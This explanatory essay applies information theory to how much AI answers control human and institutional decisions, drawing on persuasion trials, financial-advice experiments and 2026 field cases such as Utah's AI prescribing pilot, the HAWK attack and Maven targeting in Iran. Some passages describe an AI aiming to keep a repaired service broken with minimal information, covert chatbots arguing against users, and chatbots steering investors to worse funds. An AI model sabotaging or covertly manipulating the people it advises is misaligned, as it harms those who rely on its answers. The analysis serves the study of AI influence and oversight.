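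In Bania's elementary example, a controller takes a noisy measurement of an object's position and then shifts the object towards zero, aiming to minimise the mean squared distance that remains. The measurement errors and starting positions are normally distributed. Each bit of information can cut the remaining mean squared distance to no less than a quarter of its previous value, and the best strategy achieves this limit. The same rule holds whether the distances are millimetres or kilometres.

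Within one decision problem, the exchange rate does follow a pattern. *Call the Dentist! A (Con-)Cavity in the Value of Information* (2024) argues that the value of information is concave under a natural measure of its quantity, so each further bit adds no more value than the one before. The measure assumes that the decision-maker gets the most useful information of a given quantity. The example of the official with a 4-bit key is consistent with this, even though each extra bit of the key doubled the chance that the message would work, because the first bit of a key is a poor use of one bit. An AI that learned the whole key one day in four, and nothing on the other days, would also receive one bit a day on average, but it would succeed about 30% of the time, against 12.5% for an AI that always knew only the first bit.

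Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026), in *Information-theoretic analysis of world models in optimal reward maximizers*, calculate how much an optimal policy reveals about its environment. They consider one with n states and m actions, where every possible set of transition probabilities is equally likely beforehand. They prove that a deterministic policy that is optimal for any non-constant reward conveys exactly n log m bits about the environment, because there are m^n deterministic policies and, by symmetry, each is equally likely to be optimal. With 1,024 states and four actions, the complete policy carries 2,048 bits about the environment, though each choice of action carries at most two.

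### How much information a goal requires

A 2026 research fellowship at Dovetail Research, where Harwood and colleagues work, produced a theorem that adds a goal to the Touchette–Lloyd framework. The original proof also works for a controller that moves the world away from a chosen distribution, since low entropy means being far from the uniform distribution. But moving the world towards a goal required a new argument. The goal can be unpredictable, like the best strategy in poker, which mixes raising, calling and folding so that opponents can't exploit it.

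In the theorem, a policy's loss is the relative entropy from the goal distribution to the distribution of results, averaged over starting states. If only one result is acceptable, the loss in a given starting state is −log₂ of the chance of achieving that result. The loss is 0 if success is certain and 1 bit if the policy succeeds half the time.

The next step compares the policy with a "blurred" version of itself. For an AI, we can picture taking a year of its answers and dealing them out to the days in random order. Each answer appears as often as before but no longer depends on the situation. If the recipient has side information, S, we shuffle answers only among days that look the same to the recipient. With A for the action, the theorem is

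L(blurred) − L(actual) ≤ I(X;A|S) + correction.

The correction is on the order of the square root of L(actual), so it is zero for a policy that always achieves its goal. We can also replace the blurred policy with the best policy that uses only S, since no other policy that uses only S has a smaller loss. This baseline starts from the actual distribution, unlike the one in the original bound.

Guessing a 4-bit key shows why the theorem needs a correction. A random guess succeeds once in 16 attempts, a loss of 4 bits. Suppose an informed guesser succeeds half the time and otherwise picks evenly among the wrong keys. Its loss is 1 bit, which is 3 bits less than for random guessing, but its guesses carry only 1.05 bits of information about the key. At 99% success the gap is much smaller: the loss falls by 3.99 bits, and the guesses carry 3.88 bits of information.

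In the first example, rain and dry weather are equally likely, and someone has to go out suitably equipped. They can take an umbrella, leave it behind or stay at home. Without looking at the weather, they can do no better than toss a coin between the first two, which has a loss of 1 bit. If they succeed 99% of the time in either weather, a direct calculation shows that their choices must carry at least 0.92 bits of information about the weather. The Touchette–Lloyd bound can't establish that the choices carry any, because staying at home always results in failure and so removes a full bit of entropy without information. The successful person removes only 0.92 bits, which is less than can be removed without looking at the weather.

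The author's last example has a service with six kinds of fault and five possible repairs. In a simplified version, all six faults are equally likely, one repair fixes two of them, and each of the other four fixes one. A policy that always restores the service removes all log₂ 6 = 2.58 bits of uncertainty about its state. But a repair that fixes one fault fails on the other five. If the only possible results are "working" and "not working", the repair merges those five faults into one state. So Δmax = log₂ 5 = 2.32 bits, and the original bound shows only that the policy has at least 0.26 bits of information.

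With the goal "working", the best uninformed policy picks the double repair a third of the time and each of the others a sixth of the time, and its loss is 2.25 bits. A policy that never fails has no correction term, so it must have at least 2.25 bits of information about the fault. The right choice of repair carries exactly that much. When several repairs fix the same fault, the author gives a procedure that starts with equal weights on all the repairs and adjusts them step by step towards the best uninformed policy.

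Now suppose a technician carries out the repairs and an AI advises her. She can't see what is wrong and has one attempt. The repair depends on the fault only through the answer, so by the data-processing inequality the answer must carry at least 2.25 bits about the fault. The AI therefore needs at least five possible answers to guarantee success. The original bound would require only two.

She needs less information from the answer if she already knows something about the fault. Suppose a warning light shows whether the fault is one of three, two of which share a repair, or one of the other three. Her best strategy without the answer then has a loss of 1.25 bits, so the answer must add at least 1.25 bits to the information from the light. Three possible answers are enough if she reads each one together with the light. If she can try all five repairs in turn, she needs no advice and the theorem's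 minimum is zero bits.

An AI whose goal was to keep the service broken would need much less information about the fault. If the technician always carries out the repair the AI names, the best way to keep the service down without information about the fault is to pick at random among the four single repairs. This strategy has a loss of 0.28 bits, so 0.28 bits of information about the fault are enough to make every repair fail, compared with 2.25 bits to make every repair work. If the permitted answers include "switch it off and leave it", the AI needs no information about the fault.

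## Controlled trials: how answers move decisions, and what recipients make of them

The technician in the last example always carries out the repair the AI names, but most people follow advice only some of the time. The Touchette–Lloyd bound is a theorem and holds however people behave, so no trial of AI advice tests it. But trials can estimate how strongly an answer affects a decision and how much the result depends on who receives the answer, and we need both quantities to apply the bound to people.

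### How far a conversation moves people

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, ran four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, each participant rated a UK policy proposal from 0 to 100, exchanged messages with an AI or a human who argued for it, and rated it again. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic. Compared with that group, the AI persuaders raised agreement by about 13 points, members of the public by 4.7, professional canvassers by 6.9, and elite debaters (four of them world champions) by 8.3.

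One of the experiments also tested the AI with shorter, slower messages. The AI normally wrote 294 words per message and replied within a second, whereas the debaters wrote 54 words and took a minute and a half. When the researchers held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, it wrote about four fifths fewer words, but its effect fell by only about 30%, from about 14 points to just under 10. It then did no better than debaters who had spent eight hours practising against it and studying its methods. The researchers changed length and speed together, so we can't tell how much each contributed. Even the short messages ran to more than 2,000 bits each at eight bits a character, so we can infer little from the experiment about an Oracle limited to a few bits.

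The number of factual claims in a conversation closely predicted how persuasive it was. The unrestricted AI made about 37 claims and the restricted one about 12. Participants were poor at checking these claims. The share that were false had almost no correlation with whether participants thought their partner had lied or made things up. Most participants had little side information on these topics to check the answers against.

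The fourth experiment measured a decision about real money instead of a rating. Each participant could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. People who had talked to the AI gave 21 pence more than the control group, and people who had talked to professional fundraisers gave 7 pence more. About four and a half months later, the researchers offered a new bonus, and neither kind of conversation still had a detectable effect. The AI's effect on political ratings had also faded, from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months.

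Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, measured attitudes and behaviour in the same experiments and found sizable effects on political behaviour. In the later paper, Hackenburg and colleagues cite this work as evidence that effects on attitudes and behaviour can be uncorrelated, and that information-dense conversations are less effective at getting people to act. Estimating how much an AI controls D therefore requires measuring D directly.

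Open persuasion also requires a willing listener. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) divided 3,160 people into three groups. The first used a chatbot that covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up. The second used an ordinary chatbot, and the third used the ordinary chatbot and then had one conversation that openly tried to persuade them. Eight weeks of covert argument moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, and the single open conversation by 0.36. On a yes-or-no question about the policy, those effects are equivalent to 1 and 21 percentage points.

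The researchers conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracies, because a chatbot can't force its users to talk about politics. The covert chatbot also needed information about D₀, because it had to know a user's view before it could oppose it. The AI that could only make the water authority's manager reverse her decision had the same need. Even with that information, the chatbot achieved very little.

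### From percentages to bits

To turn results like these into mutual information, we need to know how often people make each choice after each answer. Suppose an AI gives two answers equally often, and people choose "yes" with probability p after one and q after the other. Then

I(M;D) = h((p + q)/2) − [h(p) + h(q)]/2,

where h is the entropy of a yes-or-no choice, as in the example of the faulty sensor.

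As an illustration, suppose 50% of people say yes after one answer and 71% after the other. The 21-point gap matches the effect of the open conversation, but the 50% is invented. Averaged over the two answers, 60.5% say yes, which gives 0.968 bits of uncertainty about the decision. Knowing the answer leaves 1 bit of uncertainty after the first and 0.869 after the second, or 0.934 on average. The answer therefore carries about 0.03 bits about the decision, out of a possible 1.

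With shares of 50% and 51%, to match the covert chatbot, the information is 0.00007 bits. An effect 21 times smaller gives more than 400 times less information because, for small effects, the number of bits grows with the square of the difference between the shares.

Chatbots can have weak control over each recipient and still have strong control over what the recipients decide together. Suppose a million people vote independently in a referendum, and each votes yes with probability 50.5% if chatbots argue for the proposal and 49.5% if they argue against it. One person's vote carries only 0.00007 bits about which side the chatbots took. But chance typically moves the yes share by only about 0.05 percentage points, so the chatbots' side is almost certain to win, and the result carries practically one bit. It can't carry more, because the chatbots chose between only two sides. Real voters influence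 one another and hear from rival campaigns, so no actual referendum would be this simple.

Most persuasion trials don't report the shares that the formula needs. Hackenburg and colleagues come close, reporting that 48% of people who initially opposed a proposal supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24–34% across the groups of human persuaders. But all the persuaders argued for the proposal, so the figures don't show what the same people would have chosen if the AI had argued against it.

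### One choice, two opposite recommendations

*AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making* (Greubel, Guhling and Herweg, 2026) reports the right kind of data. Participants decided how much to invest and then chose between two funds that tracked the same fictitious index. One fund charged more per purchase and the other took a larger cut at the end. The amount invested determined which fund was better, whatever the market did. The chatbot knew the amount and all the fees. It had to promote one fund, chosen at random, and investors didn't know about this instruction.

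In one version, the chatbot belonged to the investor's bank, and investors knew that another participant, who represented the bank, would receive a bonus that depended on their choice. In other versions, human advisers earned a commission if the investor picked the fund the adviser had to promote. The paper gives the share of investors who chose the better fund. The last column of the table follows from those shares if advisers promote the better and the worse fund equally often; the paper doesn't report it.

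| Adviser | Chose the better fund when the adviser promoted it | Chose the better fund when the adviser promoted the worse one | I(M;D), bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human without financial training | 80.1% | 48.8% | 0.08 |
| Professional financial adviser | 82.2% | 38.4% | 0.15 |
| Neutral chatbot | 87.2% | 34.4% | 0.23 |
| Bank's chatbot | 90.0% | 35.2% | 0.25 |

Here M is only the direction of the advice, so no adviser could score more than 1 bit. Knowing about the bank's interest didn't make investors measurably harder to steer. The chatbot also didn't need a long conversation, since investors most often sent just one message. The figure for professional advisers is the least certain, because only 200 investors took part in that version, compared with 600 in each of the others.

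Without advice, 63.7% of investors chose the better fund. With the neutral chatbot, the figure was 60.8%, averaged over its two rows of outcomes. When a chatbot promotes a fund at random, its recommendation contains no information about which fund is better, so I(X;M) = 0 in the theorem's terms, and investors as a group gain nothing. But the recommendation still carries 0.23 bits of information about what they do. The trial is therefore a real example of advice influencing decisions in a way that the information term in the Touchette–Lloyd bound doesn't measure.

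We can also use the shares to test Oberman's model, in which ε is the probability that a person follows advice. The neutral chatbot's success with the better fund implies ε = 0.65, and its success with the worse fund implies ε = 0.46. For the untrained human advisers, the figures are 0.45 and 0.23. A single ε therefore can't fit the results for both funds. Investors resisted bad advice more than good advice, which suggests that some of them were checking the recommendation against the fees.

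People don't always resist false claims more than true ones. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, asked 3,996 Americans to discuss a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with an AI that argued either for it or against it. The AI moved average belief substantially in both directions, and the researchers found no consistent advantage for the truth. Debunking produced more of the very large changes in belief. It also had a large effect on the mock social media posts that participants then wrote, while arguing for the conspiracy had little effect on them.

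Here again, decisions changed less than beliefs, because people whose belief in the theory had risen did not go on to promote it much more. Restricting what the AI could say worked better than anything the recipients did for themselves. When the researchers told the models to give only accurate information, the models became dramatically less able to promote conspiracies.

### The same adviser, different recipients

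If recipients amplify the answers they get, the same AI should achieve more with an able recipient than with a weak one. *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance* (Otis, Clarke and colleagues, 2024) reports this pattern in a field experiment with 640 entrepreneurs in Kenya. A random half received a WhatsApp contact for GPT-4, a language model instructed to act as a Kenyan business adviser, as the researchers explain in *How AI Helps the Best and Hurts the Rest* (MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East).

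The published version, *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, reports no detectable average effect on revenues and profits. But entrepreneurs whose businesses were already doing badly did nearly 10% worse because of the AI, while those doing well may have gained more than 15%. The gap between the two effects was over 0.2 standard deviations.

The two groups asked similar questions and received similar advice, so the researchers attribute the difference to which suggestions people chose to carry out. According to a summary of the article in MIT Sloan Management Review, weaker performers followed generic or misleading advice because they lacked the judgement to filter it out. If the AI offers eight suggestions and only one suits the business, the entrepreneur has to supply three bits of selection, and a poor judge of the local market may supply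 none. The AI's answers increased the benefit of good judgement, but they also gave people with poor judgement more ways to go wrong. Researchers can't randomly assign business skill, so another difference between the groups might explain part of the result.

In a medical trial, the loss came earlier. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, gave 1,298 people in the UK descriptions of medical situations from a set of ten and asked them to identify the condition and decide what to do, such as calling their doctor. They randomly assigned each participant to one of three language models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or to a control group that could use any other source.

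According to Particle.news' *Studies Find AI Chatbots Don't Improve Patient Decisions*, the models alone identified the conditions in 94.9% of cases and chose the right action in 56.3%. People using the models identified relevant conditions in under 34.5% of cases and chose the right action in under 44.2%. Scimex's *Medical decision-making not improved by AI chatbots* reports that this was no better than the control group.

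Participants only had to say what they would do, so this result doesn't reflect any difficulty in carrying out the advice. The loss of about 60 points in identifying conditions arose in the exchange between the model and the user. People may have left out symptoms that mattered, or received the right suggestion and not recognised it. The first possibility reverses the usual arrangement, in which the AI knows the state of the world and the recipient doesn't. Here the user has the description of the illness, and the AI's answer can't reflect details the user leaves out. All three models date from 2024, and newer ones may be better at asking for missing details, but a better model can't help if the user ignores its answer.

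### When ability makes less difference

The fund experiment gave the same chatbots to stronger and weaker investors. Greubel and colleagues divided participants by the amount they had decided to invest. Those who invested at least 67 of their 100 units per period had higher financial literacy on average and, without advice, did far better than the others. The table gives the share of each group that chose the better fund, with the bits calculated as before.

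| Investors | No advice | Neutral chatbot promoted the better fund | Neutral chatbot promoted the worse fund | I(M;D), bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stronger (invested 67 or more) | 87.7% | 95.0% | 48.4% | 0.22 |
| Weaker (invested 66 or less) | 28.1% | 74.4% | 15.8% | 0.27 |

Good advice narrowed the gap between the groups from about 60 points to 21 by helping the weaker investors do better. Bad advice also narrowed it, to 33 points, by making the stronger ones do worse. Greubel and colleagues therefore doubt that financial literacy alone can protect people from a biased AI.

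Bad advice lowered the share of people choosing the better fund by 39 points in the stronger group and 12 in the weaker one. The drop was smaller in the weaker group because fewer of its members would have chosen that fund without advice, so the gap doesn't show that knowledgeable people are easier to mislead. Among those who would have chosen it, the chatbot turned away the equivalent of 45% in the stronger group and 44% in the weaker one. The two groups' figures in bits are also similar, so the neutral chatbot had about as much control over one group as the other.

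The results for the bank's chatbot are less clear. Its bad advice turned away about 45% of the stronger group and 33% of the weaker one, but with only about 150 investors in each combination of group and advice, differences of this size could be chance. The division into groups is also imperfect, because the fund with the lower final charge was always better for people who invested more. Anyone who simply looked for the lower percentage would look like an expert if they invested more and a novice if they invested less.

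AI advice also seems to have narrowed a gap between real investors with more and less diversified portfolios. In *Generative AI and Retail Investment*, Baldinger (2026) studied customers of an American wealth management platform who started using its AI assistant at different times. The study was not a randomised trial, but its data linked customers' questions to their later trades. Using the assistant raised investment in index funds relative to individual stocks by 7.6 percentage points. The expected return lost to poor diversification fell by 0.43 percentage points on average, and by 1.01 points for the less diversified portfolios.

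These results may differ from those in Kenya because the right action in Kenya depended more on facts that only the recipient had. "Spread your money across the whole market" is good advice for most small investors, so it is close to a fixed answer. An AI can give it with almost no information about the reader, and the people who weren't already following it gain the most. In the fund experiment, the right choice did vary from person to person, but the chatbot already had the one number it depended on. A struggling shopkeeper in Kenya needed advice that fitted a particular shop and street, and the AI had only the information the shopkeeper gave it. If so, the recipient's ability matters most when the AI lacks information that the recipient could supply. None of the trials was designed to test that explanation, and the studies differ in many other ways.

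An answer can also change what people do without improving their understanding. Gorodnichenko and Heil (2026), in *What Would Jeeves Do?*, randomly assigned about 4,000 Americans to one of four groups. One group received figures on past inflation, one talked to an AI for up to five minutes about what inflation meant for their spending and saving, one did both and one did neither. The AI generally recommended cutting back. The conversation changed how people's expectations of inflation affected their planned and actual spending, but it left their uncertainty about inflation and their grasp of economic concepts largely unchanged. The researchers suggest that many people know what is likely to happen but not what to do about it, and the conversation gave them some of that guidance.

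Differences between recipients can arise before the AI says anything. *AI Financial Advice*, a 2026 study, collected prompts asking for advice on spending and investing from a representative sample of people, then simulated the lifetime results of following GPT-5.2's replies. The recommendations varied with gender, financial literacy and experience of AI. About two thirds of the difference between men and women in the recommended share of equities came from the prompts they wrote, and the rest came from the model's response to the gender labels. In Kenya, by contrast, differences in the questions didn't explain the gap. A complete account of how a recipient affects the outcome therefore has to cover the question as well as what happens after the answer.

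### Why accuracy and profit are not bits of entropy

The gains in these trials can't be read as entropy removed and compared with the bound. Among the weaker investors, good advice from the neutral chatbot raised the share choosing the better fund from 28.1% to 74.4%. But for an outsider trying to predict whether one of these investors would choose well, the entropy fell by only 0.04 bits, from 0.86 to 0.82. It changed so little because the advice moved most of these investors from a predictably wrong choice to a predictably right one.

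Accuracy doesn't determine mutual information either. Suppose a patient needs one of four equally likely actions, and someone chooses correctly half the time. If the mistakes are spread evenly over the other three actions, the choice carries 0.21 bits of information about what the patient needs. If the person always gets two of the actions right and swaps the other two, accuracy is still 50%, but the choice carries the full 2 bits, because a doctor who knew about the swap could recover the right action every time.

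The medical trial has no final world state, because nobody was ill and nobody received treatment. Its starting distribution is also artificial. The entropy is 3.3 bits because the researchers wrote ten scenarios and used them equally often, and it doesn't measure how uncertain a doctor would be about the next person in a waiting room. To measure the left side of the inequality, researchers would have to follow a defined set of starting states to their outcomes and record how often each outcome occurred, not just how many were good.

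Judged only by how much it reduces the entropy of profits, an AI can even appear to do better with businesses it harms than with businesses it helps. Suppose it raised the profit of every successful business in a group by exactly 15%. The differences between their profits would also grow by 15%, so if we measured profits to the nearest shilling, the entropy of a randomly chosen business's profit would rise by log₂ 1.15, or 0.20 bits. If every struggling business lost exactly 10% of its profit, the entropy for that group would fall by 0.15 bits.

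## Field cases: institutions acting on AI output

When an institution acts on an AI's output, there is usually one answer, one decision and one outcome, without the control group a trial would have. Entropy and mutual information describe how things vary over many occasions, so we can't estimate them from a single outcome. We also can't tell from a case what the institution would have done without the answer, how uncertain the result was beforehand, or how much of the decision someone had already made. The cases that reach the news tend to be striking ones, since few people write about an answer that an official read and ignored.

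Cases can still show where an institution's authority, machinery and knowledge enter the inequality. The table lists three from 2026: a pilot in Utah in which an AI prescribes acne treatments, an AI-assisted attack on a digital signature scheme called HAWK, and the US military's use of the Maven system in the war on Iran.

| | Acne pilot | HAWK | Maven |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial state, X | the patient's skin and general health | a scheme with an undiscovered weakness | what stands at each possible target, and who is there |
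| Answer, M | a treatment from a fixed list, or a referral | a mathematical attack, with code | the system's output to military staff |
| Decision, D | whether to prescribe, and what | whether to withdraw the scheme | which sites to strike |
| Side information, S | physicians' judgement, patients' later reports | the designers' expertise and their means of checking | other intelligence, warnings |
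| Final world state, W | the patient's skin after treatment | a standards process without HAWK | the sites and the people there after the strikes |
| Kind of answer | selection from a menu | new content | selection from a very large set of places |

### Acne treatments from a fixed list

Nolla Health, a digital health startup, began its one-year pilot on 5 October 2026. Patients answer questions about their health and scan their face from five angles. Within 10 to 15 minutes, the app produces a treatment plan and, if appropriate, a prescription, according to ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026). KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments* explains that the pilot is for adults with mild to moderate acne. The company told ASCO AI in Oncology, for *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026), that the AI selects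 treatments only from pathways approved in advance. Patients apply all the medicines to the skin.

None of these reports gives the length of the list. If it has 7 treatments and the AI can also refer the patient to a clinician, there are 8 possible answers, or 3 bits per patient. With 31 treatments there would be 5 bits, and with 1,023 only 10. The input would be far larger, since five one-megabyte photographs contain 40 million bits.

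The people who drew up the list probably did most of the selecting. If they started from 4,096 possible prescriptions, narrowing those to 8 would take 9 bits and picking one of the 8 would take another 3, so three quarters of the selection would have happened before any patient opened the app. They also left out the options that could do the most harm. Oral medicines go to Nolla's clinicians, and the pilot doesn't cover severe acne. The worst item on the list matters more than the number of items, as with Armstrong and O'Rourke's low-bandwidth Oracle.

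A second Utah pilot covers many more drugs, but its AI may have fewer answers to choose from. The company Doctronic runs an AI that renews prescriptions for 192 drugs for conditions such as diabetes and depression, according to *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026). A doctor chose the drug when the patient first received it, so the AI doesn't make the 7.6-bit choice of one drug out of 192. Under the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, renewals last 30, 60 or 90 days. If the AI chooses the length and can also decline, it has four possible answers, or 2 bits. If the original prescription fixes the length, the AI can only renew or decline, which is 1 bit.

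Nolla's few bits of output result in medicine because the state gives them authority. Utah ordinarily requires a licence to practise medicine. The office can agree to adjust how such a rule applies to one product for a limited time, but the head of the agency that regulates the industry must also sign, according to the office's *Frequently Asked Questions*. Nolla's contract, *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), limits the company to the services in its proposal and requires all parties to sign any amendment. Nolla may not use its terms of service to escape liability for physical harm that the AI's outputs cause.

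That authority may be incomplete. Sara Gerke, a law professor at the University of Illinois, told ASCO AI in Oncology that a state can waive its own rules but not federal ones. She asked whether the app is a medical device that needs federal review, and whether an AI may prescribe at all.

### How the physicians' role changes

According to ABC News, the company plans to have two licensed physicians independently review and approve every prescription for the first 100 patients before the patient receives it. In the second stage, with up to 500 patients, the app issues prescriptions directly and a physician reviews every case afterwards, at least weekly. In the third, a physician reviews a 10% sample each month, along with every case that involves a side effect or a referral. ASCO AI in Oncology gives a slightly different schedule, with one physician in the first stage, daily reviews in the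 second and weekly sampling in the third.

To move to the next stage, Nolla needs 95% agreement with physicians, no serious adverse events and written approval from the state. The first stage lasts at least four weeks and the second at least eight, so the third can't begin before 28 December 2026.

The recipient of the AI's answer changes between these stages. In the first, the physicians make the decision, and they can use their training and the patient's photographs as side information to block a bad answer. From the second stage on, the answer is already a prescription when it leaves the app, because the state and the company decided beforehand to let it count as one. The remaining recipients are the pharmacist, who can still decline to fill it, and the patient, who can decline to use it.

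A later review may stop a treatment early or correct the system for the next patient, but it can't undo the decision to prescribe. How well it works depends on whether mistakes repeat. With a 10% sample, the physician has a one in ten chance of seeing a particular mistake if it causes no noticeable side effect. If the AI makes the same mistake with 22 patients, the physician has about a 90% chance of seeing it at least once.

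Nolla reports that clinicians agreed with more than 96% of the AI's recommendations in real cases. Like accuracy in the trials, agreement doesn't determine how many bits the AI's choice carries about what the clinicians wanted. It would carry 2.0 bits if each of five treatments were right equally often and the errors fell evenly on the other four, but zero if 96% of patients needed the same cream and the AI prescribed it to everyone.

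Approval is also a weaker test than independent choice, because several creams may be acceptable for one patient, and a physician may approve a suggestion they hadn't thought of. The pilot could easily measure the AI's influence on the first 100 decisions by asking the physicians to write down their own prescription before they see the AI's. This is the same method as the sealed envelope in the example of the eight contractors, and it would give researchers D₀ as well as D.

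The safety target has limits too. If one patient in 100 would suffer a serious adverse event, a group of 100 patients would still have none 37% of the time. Choosing a low-risk condition therefore probably does more to protect these patients than the first-stage result can.

### A signature scheme that lasted one more day

A digital signature shows that a message or a software update came from the holder of a secret key. HAWK was an experimental signature scheme meant to remain secure against quantum computers. An international team that included Leo Ducas designed it, according to Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026). HAWK was a candidate for a US standard and had survived two years of expert review, but nobody had deployed it.

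On 28 July 2026 the AI company Anthropic announced an attack that effectively halves HAWK's key strength. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes how its model Claude Mythos Preview found the attack while working with one researcher. The work took 60 hours and about $100,000 in usage costs. Key strength is measured in bits, and a scheme with 128 bits takes about 2^128 steps to break. Halving that to 64 bits cuts the number of steps by a factor of about 18 billion billion.

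The attack uses a symmetry in HAWK's mathematical structure that earlier attacks had not used (The Hacker News, 2026). Anthropic also released code that recovers a secret key for a small version, HAWK-256, in about 3 hours and 42 minutes on a 96-core server. The designers withdrew HAWK the next day, according to PostQuantum.com's *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (2026).

This answer was new content, so nobody could have put it on a list of permitted answers in advance. An attack written out in 50,000 characters, at eight bits each, would have 400,000 bits. The decision it led to involved far less information. If the designers could withdraw, repair or defend the scheme, they had three options, and an answer of any length could carry at most 1.58 bits about which one they chose.

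The rest of the message helped make the claim believable. A one-bit answer of "HAWK is broken" would hardly have persuaded people who had spent years on the design. A worked-out attack is like the key in the example of the guarded official, except that the recipients can test whether it is the right one. Anyone with a suitable server could run the released code in an afternoon, though it demonstrates key recovery only for the small version.

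This kind of checking limits what an AI can choose. Suppose the designers withdraw a scheme only after verifying an attack on it. If the scheme is sound, no valid attack exists, and no answer can persuade them to withdraw it. If it is weak, the AI can reveal the weakness or stay silent, which is one bit of selection. The designers' side information makes a true answer more effective and a false one useless. The acne patient in the second stage of the Utah pilot has much less protection, because few patients can tell whether a prescription is the right one.

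HAWK also shows a gap in what the theorem measures. The weakness followed from a published design, so anyone who had the design already had all the information needed to find it. Shannon's measure of information ignores the difficulty of calculation, so by that measure the attack added zero bits about HAWK to what the designers knew, yet it changed their decision within a day. I(X;M|S) can therefore be zero even when an answer is very valuable, if the recipient has the facts but hasn't worked out what follows from them.

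We could instead measure the uncertainty by what experts believed. If they gave a serious weakness a 10% chance before July, the question had 0.47 bits of entropy, and if they gave it 1%, it had 0.08. A convincing attack removes all of that entropy in either case. We can't choose between these figures without estimates from before the announcement, but both are tiny compared with the work the answer saved.

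The researcher also contributed. Willison (2026) quotes some of the prompts that Anthropic published, including a complaint that the models "tend to think it is impossible to solve so they don't try". Most of the quoted prompts concern a second project, on the encryption standard AES, but they show a person choosing the target, rejecting easier ones and insisting on a publishable result. The AI's output therefore went through several rounds with one recipient, the researcher, before Anthropic published it and it reached the designers.

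Anthropic announced the second project's result, on AES, on the same day as the HAWK result. It makes an attack 200 to 800 times faster, but only on a version with seven rounds of scrambling, where the full 128-bit version has ten. Cryptography Engineering (2026), a cryptographer's blog, judged the two results "very different in quality". Neither affected any system in use, but an institution had a decision that the HAWK result could change, while the AES attack gave nobody a reason to replace the standard.

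It is hard to say how long HAWK would have lasted without the AI. The symmetry had been there from the start, and another researcher might have found it a month later or only after governments had adopted the scheme. The same answer, leading to the same decision by the designers, would have brought the withdrawal forward by a month in the first case and prevented a costly replacement of software and devices around the world in the second.

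### Targets in Iran

In the war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on 28 February 2026, AI output went to a far more powerful recipient, the US military. Maven, an AI-enabled system from Palantir, helped the military strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, according to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026). One strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab.

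The cause is in dispute. Press reports citing US officials blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI. Outlook India reported in *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026) that Palantir says there is no evidence its software was at fault. Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's Claude at the time. According to The Next Web, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had in the strike. The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November.

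Each explanation puts the failure in a different place. Outdated intelligence would mean the system's input no longer matched X, the actual state of the site. Ignored warnings would mean the military had useful side information and did not let it affect D. Over-reliance on AI would mean staff gave M too much weight relative to S. All three can be true at once. Palantir's statement is compatible with the first two, since software can process an old record correctly and still point to a school. "No evidence" of a fault is also a weaker claim than evidence that there was none.

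If the problem was old records, the data-processing inequality implies that better analysis of the same records would not have solved it. Someone would have had to make new observations or listen to a person who had. The joint-controller inequality counts everything in S, whether or not anyone uses it, so a warning that nobody acts on raises the limit without changing the result.

Even a low rate of such errors matters at this scale. If one target record in 200 is dangerously out of date and nobody checks, about five of 1,000 strikes would hit the wrong kind of place, and the chance of at least one such strike would be 99.3%.

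The military supplied the aircraft, the weapons, the authority to use them and much of the intelligence. A strike is more like flushing the whole water network than sealing one pipe, because it leaves much the same rubble whether the building was a barracks or a school. The entropy of the buildings doesn't measure the information the military needed to avoid killing children.

### How much a human decision adds

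Amodei's statement that a human decides doesn't show how much of the selection the human does. Suppose the military had 10,000 possible targets and the software picked 1,000 of them, a selection that takes about 4,700 bits to specify. If officers then rejected one proposal in 100, their choices would add about 80 bits. If they rejected half, their choices would add about 1,000 bits. In both cases, a human makes the final decision on every target. These numbers are invented, and the real ones would depend on what the software proposed and how often officers refused.

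The speed of the campaign doesn't settle it either. A thousand targets in 24 hours is one every 86 seconds, but a large enough team could still have reviewed each one carefully. At half an hour per target, the reviews would take 500 hours of work, which 21 people working at any one time could finish in a day. Officers could also have reviewed many of the targets before the war began. In that case, the decision to strike a site might have been weeks old, and Maven might have affected only the timing of the strike or the choice of weapon.

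The comparison with a war fought without Maven is equally uncertain. Staff working by hand from the same outdated record might have chosen the same school. They might also have reached it days later, after someone had corrected the record, or never reached it. To find out, investigators would need the site's prewar record, the system's output, the warnings, and the time each person approved the strike.
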